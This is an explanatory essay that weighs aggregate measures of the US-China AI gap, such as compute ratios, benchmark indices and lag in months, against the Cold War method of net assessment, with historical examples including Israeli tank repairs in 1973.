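# Whether compute ratios, benchmark scores and other totals show who holds a decisive AI advantage

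## What it means to be ahead in AI

Comparisons of artificial intelligence (AI) between companies or countries usually rely on one number, such as a country's total AI chips, a model's average score across many tests, or the months by which one country's best model trails another's. A number that sums up an actor's resources or abilities in this way is an aggregate measure. In 2026 a reader could find very different figures for the gap between the United States and China. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, put it at 2.7 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put it at seven months, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put it at ten to one. A reader who saw only one of these figures could expect anything from a near tie (2.7 per cent) to an overwhelming lead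 (ten to one).

Governments restrict chip exports partly because of figures such as compute ratios and benchmark scores, and developers cite them when arguing about how fast to build. Both want to know whether one side's lead is large enough to decide a contest. Analysts disagree about whether totals are enough to determine this or whether it requires a detailed study of how the two sides would compete.

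### The basic measures

Compute is the processing capacity available to train and run AI systems, in practice specialised chips in data centres. Chips differ, so analysts must convert them to a common unit to get a total. Chris McGuire, a former US State Department official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, describes this total as the quality of the chips times their quantity. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in breach of American export rules, made about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for the Chinese company Huawei. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim counts these as equal to roughly one million H100s, a 2023 chip from the American company Nvidia. Such conversions require judgement about how well chips work in use. McGuire thinks Huawei's best chip comes close to an H100 on paper but does quite a bit worse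 in use.

A compute ratio is one actor's compute divided by another's. Published ratios for the United States and China vary widely. Dan Wang gave roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from about the same time, gave roughly sixteen to one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as coding or mathematics problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks make it possible to compare models on the same tasks, although developers can tune a model to a particular test, as SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* points out. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores about 152. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart.

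The lag is the time a trailing actor takes to match a level the leader has already reached. Epoch AI's figure of seven months is an average for the period since 2023, during which the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It measures how long ago American developers reached the level that Chinese developers have now matched. It does not predict when Chinese developers will draw level, because American developers keep improving.

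"Net assessment" is a term from American defence planning for a comparison of two sides that studies how their strengths and weaknesses would interact in a specified contest. Writers on AI sometimes use it more loosely. The ChinaTalk interview has the term in its title, but McGuire argues there that the total amount of computing power is what matters. A net assessment in the strict sense would also examine what each side wants the compute for and how the other side could respond.

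### Inputs, outputs and effects

Much of the confusion over who is ahead comes from comparing different stages of the same process. Inputs are the chips, money, talent, electricity and data that an actor puts into AI. Outputs are what its models can do. Effects are what the actor can achieve with those models in a market, in a factory or on a battlefield. Astral Codex Ten divides the process in nearly the same way, into compute, models and applications. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, similarly separates "upstream" factors from the capability of the best models and from "downstream" uses.

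SAN lists five common yardsticks, none of which directly measures the effects of AI. Compute, talent and investment are inputs, and benchmark results are outputs. The adoption rate comes closest to measuring effects, but it counts how many firms use AI without showing what they achieve with it.

Whether the United States or China is ahead in AI depends on the stage and the measure, so accurate figures can support either claim. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but American developers have more chips and better models. According to SAN, AI has reached 67 per cent of Chinese manufacturing, nearly double the American share. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

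A lead at one stage also carries over only partly to the next, and electricity is the clearest example. Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and spare power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese developers lack, so it helps little while those are scarce.

A country with less compute can still build models that perform nearly as well as its rival's. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models with far fewer chips. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain Chinese results. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher interviewed in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), expects that the performance gap would be bigger without it. If so, a Chinese model's score partly reflects American inputs. Heim's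 own essay draws a comparison with factories, in which a firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product but cannot make many. A country short of chips might similarly match its rival on a benchmark but be able to run far fewer copies of the model.

AI's effects depend on even more factors than its outputs do. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models one or two years behind and concentrating on putting them to use. A weaker model that already runs robots, drones and missile targeting could then matter more than a stronger one that answers questions in a data centre. Astral Codex Ten considers this strategy practical unless AI begins to improve itself very quickly, and nobody can tell whether it will by counting chips or comparing benchmark scores.

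### Being ahead and being able to decide the result

People who say a country is "ahead" in AI may be making any of several claims, and they often treat evidence for the weakest claim as proof of the strongest.

Being ahead in AI means only ranking higher than a rival on a particular measure. The United States is clearly ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from there. The index does not show what a country can do with that lead.

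To show that an AI lead matters, a claim must name a contest and explain how the lead would change the result. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives one such explanation in an essay that Qian quotes. He argues that democracies can slow their own AI development for safety only by as much as they lead, because a rival that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. For that purpose, a seven-month lead has a fairly definite value. It would allow a pause of about seven months, perhaps longer if Chinese developers had no new American models to learn from.

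A decisive advantage is one large enough for its holder to impose an outcome despite the other side's best response. Because it depends on what the opponent can do, it is much harder to establish than a lead. According to the think tank Brookings, the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do. China, however, is putting more of its effort into efficient models and into spreading AI through its economy. Figures for American spending don't show whether compute and the race for AGI will settle the contest. In the most extreme version, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls a decisive strategic advantage, the holder could dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically, though a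 much smaller advantage would be enough to decide a smaller contest.

People discussing AI policy rarely specify how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a longer American lead how far ahead would be far enough, and got no clear answer. The policies implied that a larger lead was always better. That preference is understandable, but it provides no threshold for judging whether a measured lead is sufficient.

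### The contests

For an AI developer, winning in the ordinary commercial sense means taking customers, revenue and the best researchers from other developers, and each new model can change who is ahead. Some people in the industry mean a permanent lead, in which the leader's models speed up its own research until nobody can catch up. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would gain such a lead. National totals are a poor measure of either kind of lead, because a company can train only on the chips it can get, however many its country has. Company size is an uncertain guide too. DeepSeek, for example, had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

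There is less agreement about what states are competing with one another to win. Heim lists several things that companies and governments may be racing towards, including the use of AI across the economy, robots, and human-like AGI. Winning could therefore mean faster growth, a military advantage or, at the extreme, the power to shut down every other country's AI programme by threat or force. In each case, the winner gets an outcome the other state would have prevented if it could. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* identifies two obstacles to judging this contest from outside. Analysts are unsure which factors to weigh most heavily and how they interact, and neither governments nor companies have a reason to disclose their progress or constraints.

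Misuse actors, meaning people or groups who use AI to cause serious harm, compete with those who defend against them. An attacker wins by causing one serious harm, such as a crippling cyberattack or the release of a dangerous pathogen, while the defenders must prevent or contain every attempt. The attacker doesn't need to be ahead of anyone or own a data centre. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. This figure describes general capability, so it is only a rough guide to how much such a model would help with an attack.

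Defenders can use those months to prepare, but how much the time helps may depend on the field. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column on export controls, calls it crucial that cyber defenders have the latest AI tools before hackers do. It treats biology as a separate problem, because attackers with an AI-made pathogen would always move first, and defenders would need to stop it before it spread. Four months might be long enough to repair a lot of software, but it would be a short time for developing a vaccine and distributing it.

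### The two answers

People who judge by totals believe that AI capabilities depend mainly on resources, especially compute, so a large enough ratio between two actors' resources shows which will prevail. They think the details of a contest make only a small difference, and that many of those details result from the resources.

Those who prefer net assessment argue that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strengths and weaknesses interact, including what each side wants and how it would respond to the other's moves. They say a total leaves this out, so a side with the same ratio can win one contest and lose another.

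The disagreement comes down to six points:

- Whether fixed ratios predict outcomes. Soldiers have long repeated that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If a threshold ratio of this kind works anywhere, it ought to work in war, where there are many more finished contests to check it against than AI can offer.
- What compute buys. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that Chinese talent will not make up for a shortage of chips, because new algorithms leak from one country to the other and because finding them takes compute in the first place. Sceptics can reply that the best Chinese models are only about six months behind, which is much closer than any published compute ratio would lead one to expect.
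- What a score gap means. A few points may separate two models that a user could hardly tell apart, or a model that can finish a dangerous task from one that fails at the last step.
- How large a lead must be. If AI comes to do its own research, some forecasters think that a lead of mere months could be decisive. Without such an acceleration, a rival might make up the same months in the ordinary course of work.
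- Whether ratios fit misuse. A small group may need only enough capability for one attack, in which case the defenders' greater resources protect them only where they can bring those resources to bear in time.
- Whether judgement beats counting. A detailed assessment can take in what a total omits, but it also gives the assessor more places to go wrong, and a simple count is easier for someone else to check.

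## The case for judging by totals

Some people who judge an AI contest by totals use compute, which they regard as the resource that limits the rest. Others use test scores, because scores measure what models can do. The two groups often disagree about how far ahead a country is, but both believe one well-chosen number is a better guide than a long list of considerations.

### Compute as the limiting resource

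A developer needs compute to train new models, to run experiments on how to train better ones, and to run finished models for users. The same chips can usually do any of this work, so a developer with too few has to choose. If it serves more customers, it has less compute left for its next model.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas writes that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 AI chips and that a single leading model could need millions by 2030.

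*Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project defending its scenario *AI 2027*, argues that algorithms, researchers and electricity will not make up for China's shortage of chips by 2027 or 2028, when the group expects the contest to be decided. Spare electricity helps China little while it is short of chips, and the group expects American companies to find enough power for those years.

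Algorithms spread too quickly to give either country much of an edge. Researchers can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it or reading papers about it, and companies hire one another's staff and ask them what they know. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. A government could try to stop the leaks, but if it moved researchers to a military base and took away their phones, many would quit. When both sides have similar algorithms, the side with more compute can do more with them.

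The argument about researchers is less obvious. China has four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. For the sake of argument, the AI Futures Project grants China an eventual two- to fourfold advantage in talent and asks how much that would help if compute stayed the same. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) considers a far more extreme case, in which an AI system can do the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and runs as 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. This would expand the research workforce roughly 1,000-fold, but the paper estimates that AI software would improve only 25 times faster.

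The main reason to judge by totals such as compute is that researchers have to wait for experiments. A team thinks of an idea, writes the code, tries it in a small training run and studies the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI could speed up the coding about 100 times. Without more chips, the training runs would still take as long as before, and the team would spend most of its time waiting for them to finish. OpenAI's budget is consistent with this, since the company spends six times as much on compute as on labour, according to the AI Futures Project.

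The figure of 25 is uncertain, because Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations, and they later added a warning that their forecast depended heavily on intuition. The figure also gives less reason to dismiss a talent advantage than the AI Futures Project suggests when it says that two to four times the talent "barely even registers". If every doubling of the workforce sped up research by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.4, and four times the talent would nearly double the pace. The argument that talent won't give China a decisive advantage therefore depends more on how fast algorithms leak, and on whether China has a talent advantage at all. The AI Futures Project doubts that it does, because American companies recruit worldwide.

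Compute is also easier to track than other inputs, because chips are physical objects with a location and an owner, and a handful of companies control their supply. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls compute the input that governments can most easily influence. A data centre is useful as soon as it opens, while researchers take years to train. The paper also predicts that a lead in compute will compound. A developer that gets its chips running sooner can build a stronger model, which brings in customers and money and gives its own staff better tools for building the next one.

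### National totals and single projects

The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. In the group's scenario, China is only three to six months behind despite this five-to-one gap. The group explains that no country trains a model on all its chips. Progress depends on how much compute a single project can use, and in the United States many companies each hold a share of the chips.

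The group's own estimates, as shares of the world's advanced chips, give very different ratios depending on what one compares:

| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| One well-known company | Google, 15% | DeepSeek, 1% | 15 to 1 |
| Leading project in the scenario, 2026–27 | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 to 1 |

For the last row, the AI Futures Project deliberately chose three assumptions that favour China: China quickly gathers two-thirds of its chips into one national project, American companies stay separate, and Washington keeps enforcing its export controls badly. If any of these is wrong, the American lead is larger.

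Harithas reaches a similar conclusion in the CSIS paper. He argues that compute should be the main unit for measuring the competition between the United States and China, and he estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. But he denies that the national total decides anything, because China needs only enough chips in one project for one of its laboratories to keep up. He thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips.

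The two analyses differ on when the shortage will hurt China most. Harithas expects it to matter more with time, because China cannot keep assembling clusters from smuggled, modified and Chinese-made chips once a single model requires millions of them. The AI Futures Project expects the American advantage to be most secure in 2027 and 2028. It thinks China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come in the 2030s instead, because China may by then be making large numbers of advanced chips.

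### AI workers

Heim makes a different argument for compute in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), based on how it is used after a model is trained. He suggests thinking of each running copy of a model as a remote employee, with compute determining how many a country can run. If the United States has ten times China's compute and the two countries' models are equally good, it can put ten times as many AI workers into drug discovery, logistics or AI research. Their work makes the economy more productive, so the advantage grows over time.

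This is the point of his comparison with a firm that has few production lines. Even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so China can set aside enough for a few important projects, but that leaves too little to support many leading developers or train many models at once. Heim puts the American share of compute at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12. That is nearer six to one than ten to one, but the same reasoning applies to both ratios.

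Heim expected Chinese models to catch up with American ones during 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, they were still about six months behind in late 2026. But his argument doesn't depend on the models being equal, and a better American model would only add to the advantage. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, made much the same case on the podcast Faster, Please! in August 2026. He said that leading capabilities were spreading and models were becoming cheaper to run, but that using them at scale still took enormous numbers of chips.

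Having more compute gives a country a proportionally larger AI workforce only if each copy of a model uses about as much compute there as in the other country. A developer with a more efficient model can run more copies on each chip. There must also be enough useful work for all the copies, and a country that is slow to adopt AI could leave much of its larger workforce idle.

### The case for scores

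Supporters of test scores object that compute shows only what a developer might achieve. The developer could waste its chips on a failed training run or lack the electricity to run them. A test measures the finished model, so the analyst doesn't have to work out how much chips, talent and borrowed ideas each contributed. Scores can also capture the effect of chips that are hard to count. Harithas left smuggled chips out of his total for China because he could not reliably estimate how many there were, but if they helped to train a better model, its scores should reflect that.

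A single test can mislead. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in software, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That result alone would have suggested that China had taken the lead in hacking. But the economics blogger Noah Smith points out on Noahpinion that Mythos 5 was well ahead on related tests. On turning known flaws into working attacks, it scored 78 per cent to GLM-5.3's 54.4 per cent, and in a six-hour trial it completed 247 attack-development tasks to GLM-5.3's 130.

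Averaging over many tests reduces the effect of one odd result. It works best when the tests mostly agree about which models are better, and they do. Epoch AI compared the rankings from different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order. The correlation was almost as high for tests of different subjects (0.68) as for tests of the same subject (0.79). In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 96 versions of leading models on 12 benchmarks and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores. Allowing for several abilities still gave slightly better predictions of how models would do on tests of professional work, so one number loses some information.

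Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that test results will therefore tend to agree when they cover models from many years, and may agree less for models released close together. Those are usually the models people want to compare in a close race.

Index points have no obvious meaning to most readers. Commenters on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that no score on the scale marks human-level ability. Stating the gap as a lag in months avoids this problem. 80,000 Hours predicts, for example, that any danger from the most powerful American model will also come from a Chinese model about six months later. A government can plan around that estimate without knowing how the index is calculated.

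### Practical advantages

Other people can check a published total. Epoch AI makes the code for its index public, and its table of models gives an uncertainty range for each score. Someone who distrusts a result can repeat the calculation or leave out a test they think is unfair. The index also avoids the expense of running new tests, because its method, described in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combines existing results. A private expert judgement is harder to examine, since two experts can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts without showing exactly where they differ.

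Totals also make it harder to argue from selected examples. Qian describes how people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up while the Epoch index showed it months behind. They treated Chinese government targets as achievements and took single successes to represent the whole industry. An analyst who commits to a measure in advance is less free to select evidence this way. The choice of measure still leaves some freedom, since someone who wants to show a large American lead can cite compute and someone who wants to show a small one can cite a benchmark. Qian's example also suggests that good numbers may not change many minds, because people went on believing that China was about to win.

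Speed matters because models change often. Fedasiuk said that within a year, the time between major releases had fallen from about six months to a couple of months, or even weeks at some companies. A detailed study that took a year would describe models that their developers had already replaced, whereas analysts can update an index as soon as new results come in. In tests on simulated data, Epoch AI could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

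Published figures leave out whatever developers and governments keep secret. Smith notes on Noahpinion that Anthropic finished training the original Mythos in January 2026 but did not release a preview until April, and that the company says it has better models in-house. A lag measured between release dates does not include the time between training and release. Harithas suggests that China could hide large compute clusters at aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use would attract no attention, and that Americans might learn of a breakthrough one or two years late. He also warns of "legibility theater", in which analysts measure what is easy to count instead of what matters.

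### Where the two camps disagree

A country's lead in compute can grow while its lead in benchmark scores stays roughly the same, as has happened with the United States and China. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports Epoch AI's estimates that the American share of the world's new AI compute was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. But 80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models lag by six and a half months, slightly less than Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023.

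Those who favour compute think benchmark scores are misleading. In the RAND essay, Heim calls the narrow gap on benchmarks "neither permanent nor strategically decisive". He expects the larger compute total to matter because it can support more AI workers, whose number no benchmark measures. He also thinks export controls may hurt Chinese training more as clusters grow. He estimates that China might need 300,000 of its best chips to equal 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that the Chinese chips would use more power and be harder to operate as one system.

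Those who favour scores can answer that an advantage that has not yet produced a much better model is only a prediction. American companies have had several times China's compute for years, yet their Chinese competitors have stayed within months of them. If more compute eventually opens a wide gap, the scores should show it, and until they do there is little reason to act as though the gap already exists.

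The disagreement is partly about which contest matters. Smith imagines a hacking contest in which the country with the best model can break into any system that a weaker model defends. Quality would decide that contest, and having many slightly worse models might be no protection. Quantity could matter more in ordinary economic work, where a company might gain more from 10,000 competent AI workers than from 1,000 slightly better ones. The choice of contest also affects policy. Heim wants the United States to concentrate on spreading AI through its economy and around the world. He thinks it would be a mistake to panic each time a Chinese model catches up, whereas someone who fears the hacking contest would worry each time.

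### Totals as a first screen

Few supporters of totals think that a number is enough on its own. Epoch AI calls the assumption behind its own index over-simplified, and even the AI Futures Project, which says that "it all comes down to compute", limits that claim to the next few years. In the modest version of their view, a total is a first screen that shows which cases need closer examination.

Totals alone would settle some comparisons. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips, which is enough to conclude that they will not soon train the world's best model on their own soil. Totals are less conclusive for the United States and China. The national ratio of five to one is large, but the ratio between leading projects in the AI Futures Project's scenario is at most two to one, which is close enough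 for other factors to change the result.

On this view, a large ratio also puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the smaller side to win, and they should be able to say how it would. Astral Codex Ten, which accepts the compute case, offers one such explanation in China's "fast follow" strategy, which relies on the country's strength in manufacturing. A general remark that China is good at catching up would not be enough, because the explanation has to be specific enough for an analyst to investigate.

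The screen works only for contests where the chosen total is relevant. Fedasiuk divides the competition into building the most capable models, getting domestic companies to use them, spreading them abroad, and making society resilient to the disruption they cause. Benchmark scores measure the capability of the best models fairly directly, and compute limits how widely a country can use AI at home or supply it to others. Neither measures whether a country's hospitals and water systems could withstand an attack, so an analyst would have to examine their defences directly.

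## The case for net assessment

Supporters of net assessment object that a total measures what one side has, while a government preparing for a contest needs to know what it could do against a particular opponent who is also trying to win. Military analysts developed this objection during the Cold War, when they had to judge whether American forces could cope with Soviet ones.

### Marshall's argument

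In the 1960s most published comparisons of military power listed each side's soldiers, divisions, bombers and ships. Andrew Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, called this "an evasion of the problem". Marshall was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He pointed out that readers of such lists have to imagine the fighting themselves before they can conclude anything, and that they tend to assume equal forces have equal power.

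Marshall argued that military power exists only against a given opponent in a given "contingency", meaning a specific situation in which the two might fight. For example, he thought it was unclear what people meant when they said that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960, because the comparison ignored how much other countries' forces had improved in those years.

Military strength also depends on distance and transport, which a comparison of army sizes leaves out. Marshall described an attempt to map how far from home the United States and China could each keep a fixed number of military units supplied, given the existing transport routes. The places where the two were equal lay a long way into Asia, even in difficult country such as India's northern border, which contradicted a common view at the time.

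Marshall also doubted that military power is transitive in the way height is. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, Ann must be taller than Carol. But a naval power might be able to blockade an island, the island's air force might defeat a land power across the strait, and the land power might overrun the naval power's home territory. No single score could rank these three correctly, because scores are always transitive. AI could present the same difficulty, because contests may not produce consistent results even though benchmarks mostly do.

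Marshall's historical example was 1940, when Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were about as strong as its own on paper. The example is weaker evidence against totals than it first appears. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, notes that the Allies had more troops overall but fewer in the sector where the main German breakthrough came. A count of that sector might have given the right warning, but to know which sector to count, the Allies would have needed to study how Germany meant to fight. The soldiers' rule that an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, which Marshall mentioned in passing, also refers to local strength, not national totals.

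Marshall's other main complaint was that analysts treated a government as if it were one rational person. When a Soviet tank marshal argued in print against giving priority to missiles, Marshall thought the man was probably speaking for the tank forces, which were competing for money. American readers took the argument as his personal view of modern war. Published doctrine was also a poor guide to weapons development. Soviet military journals published little that was new under Stalin, yet the atomic and missile programmes both began in those years.

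Marshall also noticed that planners tend to copy their opponents. If the other side buys bombers, they buy bombers, even though air defences might be more useful. He thought they did this because copying spares them the uncertain work of calculating how a war would go. Two countries could therefore have similar totals because one copied the other, without being equally likely to win.

Marshall had no finished alternative. The calculations available in 1966 assumed that both sides would handle their forces equally well, which he thought was rare in real wars. He also believed that forecasting an opponent's forces more than four or five years ahead required an understanding of military organisations that nobody yet had.

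### The Office of Net Assessment

President Richard Nixon was unhappy with American intelligence about Soviet forces, and in November 1971 he set up a small Net Assessment Group under Marshall on the National Security Council staff. In October 1973 Marshall moved to the Pentagon, where he directed the Office of Net Assessment until 2015. According to Skypek, he wanted the work to show senior officials whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse and what was causing it. He left the choice of a solution to them.

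In *Net Assessment*, Bracken (2006) compares the term to net profit. A business subtracts its costs from its revenue, and a net assessment sets one side's actions against the other's. This requires information that governments often keep in separate departments. In the 1950s, for example, RAND analysts overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because they did not know that many Soviet bombers had unreliable engines and would have broken down over the Arctic. Even an accurate count of the bombers would not have corrected this mistake. A few intelligence officials knew about the engines, but secrecy rules prevented them from telling RAND.

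### How practitioners do it

Net assessment was so hard to define that many people described it as "what Andy Marshall does", according to Foreign Affairs' *Measures of Power* (2019). Marshall refused to give his staff a fixed procedure and compared each assessment to a doctoral thesis. But he suggested a format in 1976, and the accounts practitioners have published since overlap enough to show the main steps.

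An assessor first asks who is competing, over what, and what each side is trying to achieve, because the answers determine what is worth measuring. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, examines cases from several fields and concludes that no measure suits every problem. In the Battle of the Atlantic, for example, the Allies had beaten the German submarines by May 1943, largely through code-breaking and better ways of hunting them. Tonnage figures had shown little sign of either. In November 1942, German submarines sank nearly 730,000 tons of Allied shipping and Germany lost only 13 submarines, so anyone judging by these figures would have expected Germany to win.

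Watts, who served in Marshall's office, also describes American trials of a new air-to-air missile that included about 1,200 valid mock engagements. Situation awareness, meaning how well pilots understood what was happening around them, best explained who won. Pilots without the new missile had learned its range and turned away in time. Watts admits that nobody can reliably measure situation awareness before a fight, so the best measure for a contest may be one that assessors can only estimate.

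Assessors then look for asymmetries, or important differences in how the two sides compete. Bracken gives the example of General Motors (GM) in the 1970s. It watched Ford and Chrysler, which made cars in much the same way as GM did, and overlooked Toyota and Nissan, which managed production and stocks of parts quite differently and took its customers.

An asymmetry can reverse the meaning of a total. In 1973 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that the Soviet Union spent 6 or 7 per cent of its national output on its armed forces, about the same share as the United States. Marshall and James Schlesinger, soon to be defense secretary, saw that this was impossible. The Soviet economy was thought to be about half the size of the American one, yet Soviet military spending was higher, so the Soviet share had to be at least twice as large, or 12 per cent or more. The high spending that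 had looked like a Soviet strength was also a burden, which the United States could try to increase.

Changes over many years often matter more than the position today. Bracken notes that China went from having almost no missiles facing Taiwan to more than 800 in two decades, although the change in any one year was small. Marshall's office used ratios to track such changes. Its 1978 study of Europe gave each side's ground forces a score weighted by type of weapon, and found that the advantage of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact over NATO had grown from 1.5 to 1 in 1965 to 1.85 to 1 in 1977. The office took the increase as a sign of a growing problem but did not use the ratio to predict who would win.

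The assessor also has to learn how each side plans to fight and supply its forces, and how the opponent sees the contest. The usual error is mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon* (2011) gives an example from the late 1970s. Most American analysts expected that in a war the Soviet Union would send its attack submarines into the Atlantic to stop American reinforcements from reaching Europe. But the submarines stayed in northern waters, close to home. Marshall remembered Norwegian officers telling him in 1964 that the Soviets regarded those waters as part of their air defences. He concluded that the Soviets wanted to protect the area, partly as a refuge for their missile submarines.

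To test their conclusions, assessors use scenarios and war games, in which a team plays each side and a third team referees. They seldom use elaborate computer models. Bracken advises them to "model simple and think complex", because a large model can contain doubtful assumptions that few readers will find.

Net assessment requires information that can be hard to get. Skypek reports that the armed services were not always willing to share unfavourable assessments of their own readiness with a civilian office, and that some of the Pentagon's data were vague or out of date. An assessment can also be wrong, and critics have disputed how often Marshall's office was right.

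### The repaired tanks of 1973

The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 gave Marshall's office an early example of a misleading count. Egypt, Syria and their allies had about 4,500 tanks and Israel had 2,100. On the northern front, Syria had 1,400 and Israel had 177, a ratio of about eight to one. Counting tanks was sensible, because the CIA (1975) found that enemy tanks had hit 90 per cent of the Arab tanks destroyed in the war and at least 75 per cent of the Israeli ones. Israel nevertheless recovered from heavy early losses and won.

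Marshall's team looked at how each army repaired its tanks, whereas many Western observers credited Israel's will to survive. Israeli crews and technicians could fix a damaged tank quickly and send it back to fight, but the Egyptian army had little ability to repair tanks near the front. According to Armed Forces Journal, Israeli tanks returned to battle three times on average, while Egyptian tanks fought only until they were damaged.

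That figure may be too high. Works in Progress reports that Israel lost 840 tanks to battle damage in the fighting against Egypt and returned half of them to service. If a tank has an even chance of returning each time the enemy disables it, it will fight twice on average before it is gone for good (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2). By this rough calculation, Israel's 2,100 tanks could have fought up to 4,200 times, against 4,500 for the Arab tanks if none of those returned. With three returns each, the Israeli figure would be 8,400. On the lower estimate, repairs could have brought the two sides roughly level, but they would not by themselves explain why Israel won.

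Repair also depended on how the fighting went. Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire* describes Israeli teams going forward at night, at great risk, to recover damaged tanks. Marshall told Armed Forces Journal that Israel could do this because it dominated the battlefield. A retreating army would have had to leave its damaged tanks behind, however good its mechanics were. Net assessors look for this kind of interaction, in which winning ground made repairs possible and repairs helped to win more ground.

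Marshall learned from the war to find out which numbers mattered. His office later examined Soviet repairs and found that Soviet units had to send most broken parts back to a depot or factory. The Soviet air force bought six engines for every engine position on its aircraft, while the United States bought one and a quarter. Marshall's team concluded that Soviet forces would weaken faster than American ones in a long war. Nobody could have seen this from the number of aircraft on each side.

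### AI as several contests

Some writers on AI make a similar case without calling it net assessment. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl of Stanford University argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, including the best models, the chips and data centres that run them, the technology that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. An advantage in one area does not automatically produce an advantage in another. Kahl accepts that American companies have far more compute, but still thinks the most likely result is that each country leads in different areas. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations.

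In a May 2026 report, JPMorganChase divides the competition into seven dimensions: policy, hardware, models and software, finance, energy, social and economic effects, and military and security uses. For each, it judges which country is ahead and which way the balance is moving. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, though a more fragile one than most people assume, and that China is gaining where gains are hardest to reverse.

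The report also shows that the size of the American lead depends heavily on the measure used. The United States has 53.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China has 31.9, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, far below the published compute ratios of 7 to 1 or 16 to 1. This may be partly because many Chinese data centres lack advanced chips. By some estimates, as many as 80 per cent of them stand idle.

A longer list of totals is still not a net assessment. JPMorganChase traces how the dimensions affect one another, such as how energy limits the number of chips a country can run. But it mostly compares the two countries side by side, without naming a particular contest and working out how each would respond to the other. A reader could learn from the report who leads in all seven dimensions and still not know who would prevail in a crisis over Taiwan, for example.

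Adding up the dimensions can also give the wrong answer if each depends on the others. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* says that compute is useless without energy, data and skilled people, so an AI effort is only as strong as its weakest input. Suppose one country scores 9, 9, 9 and 1 on these four inputs and another scores 5 on each. The first has the higher average, 7 against 5, but if the lowest score sets the limit, the second leads 5 to 1. The AI Futures Project could reply that chips are China's weakest input, so the compute ratio is the right measure to watch.

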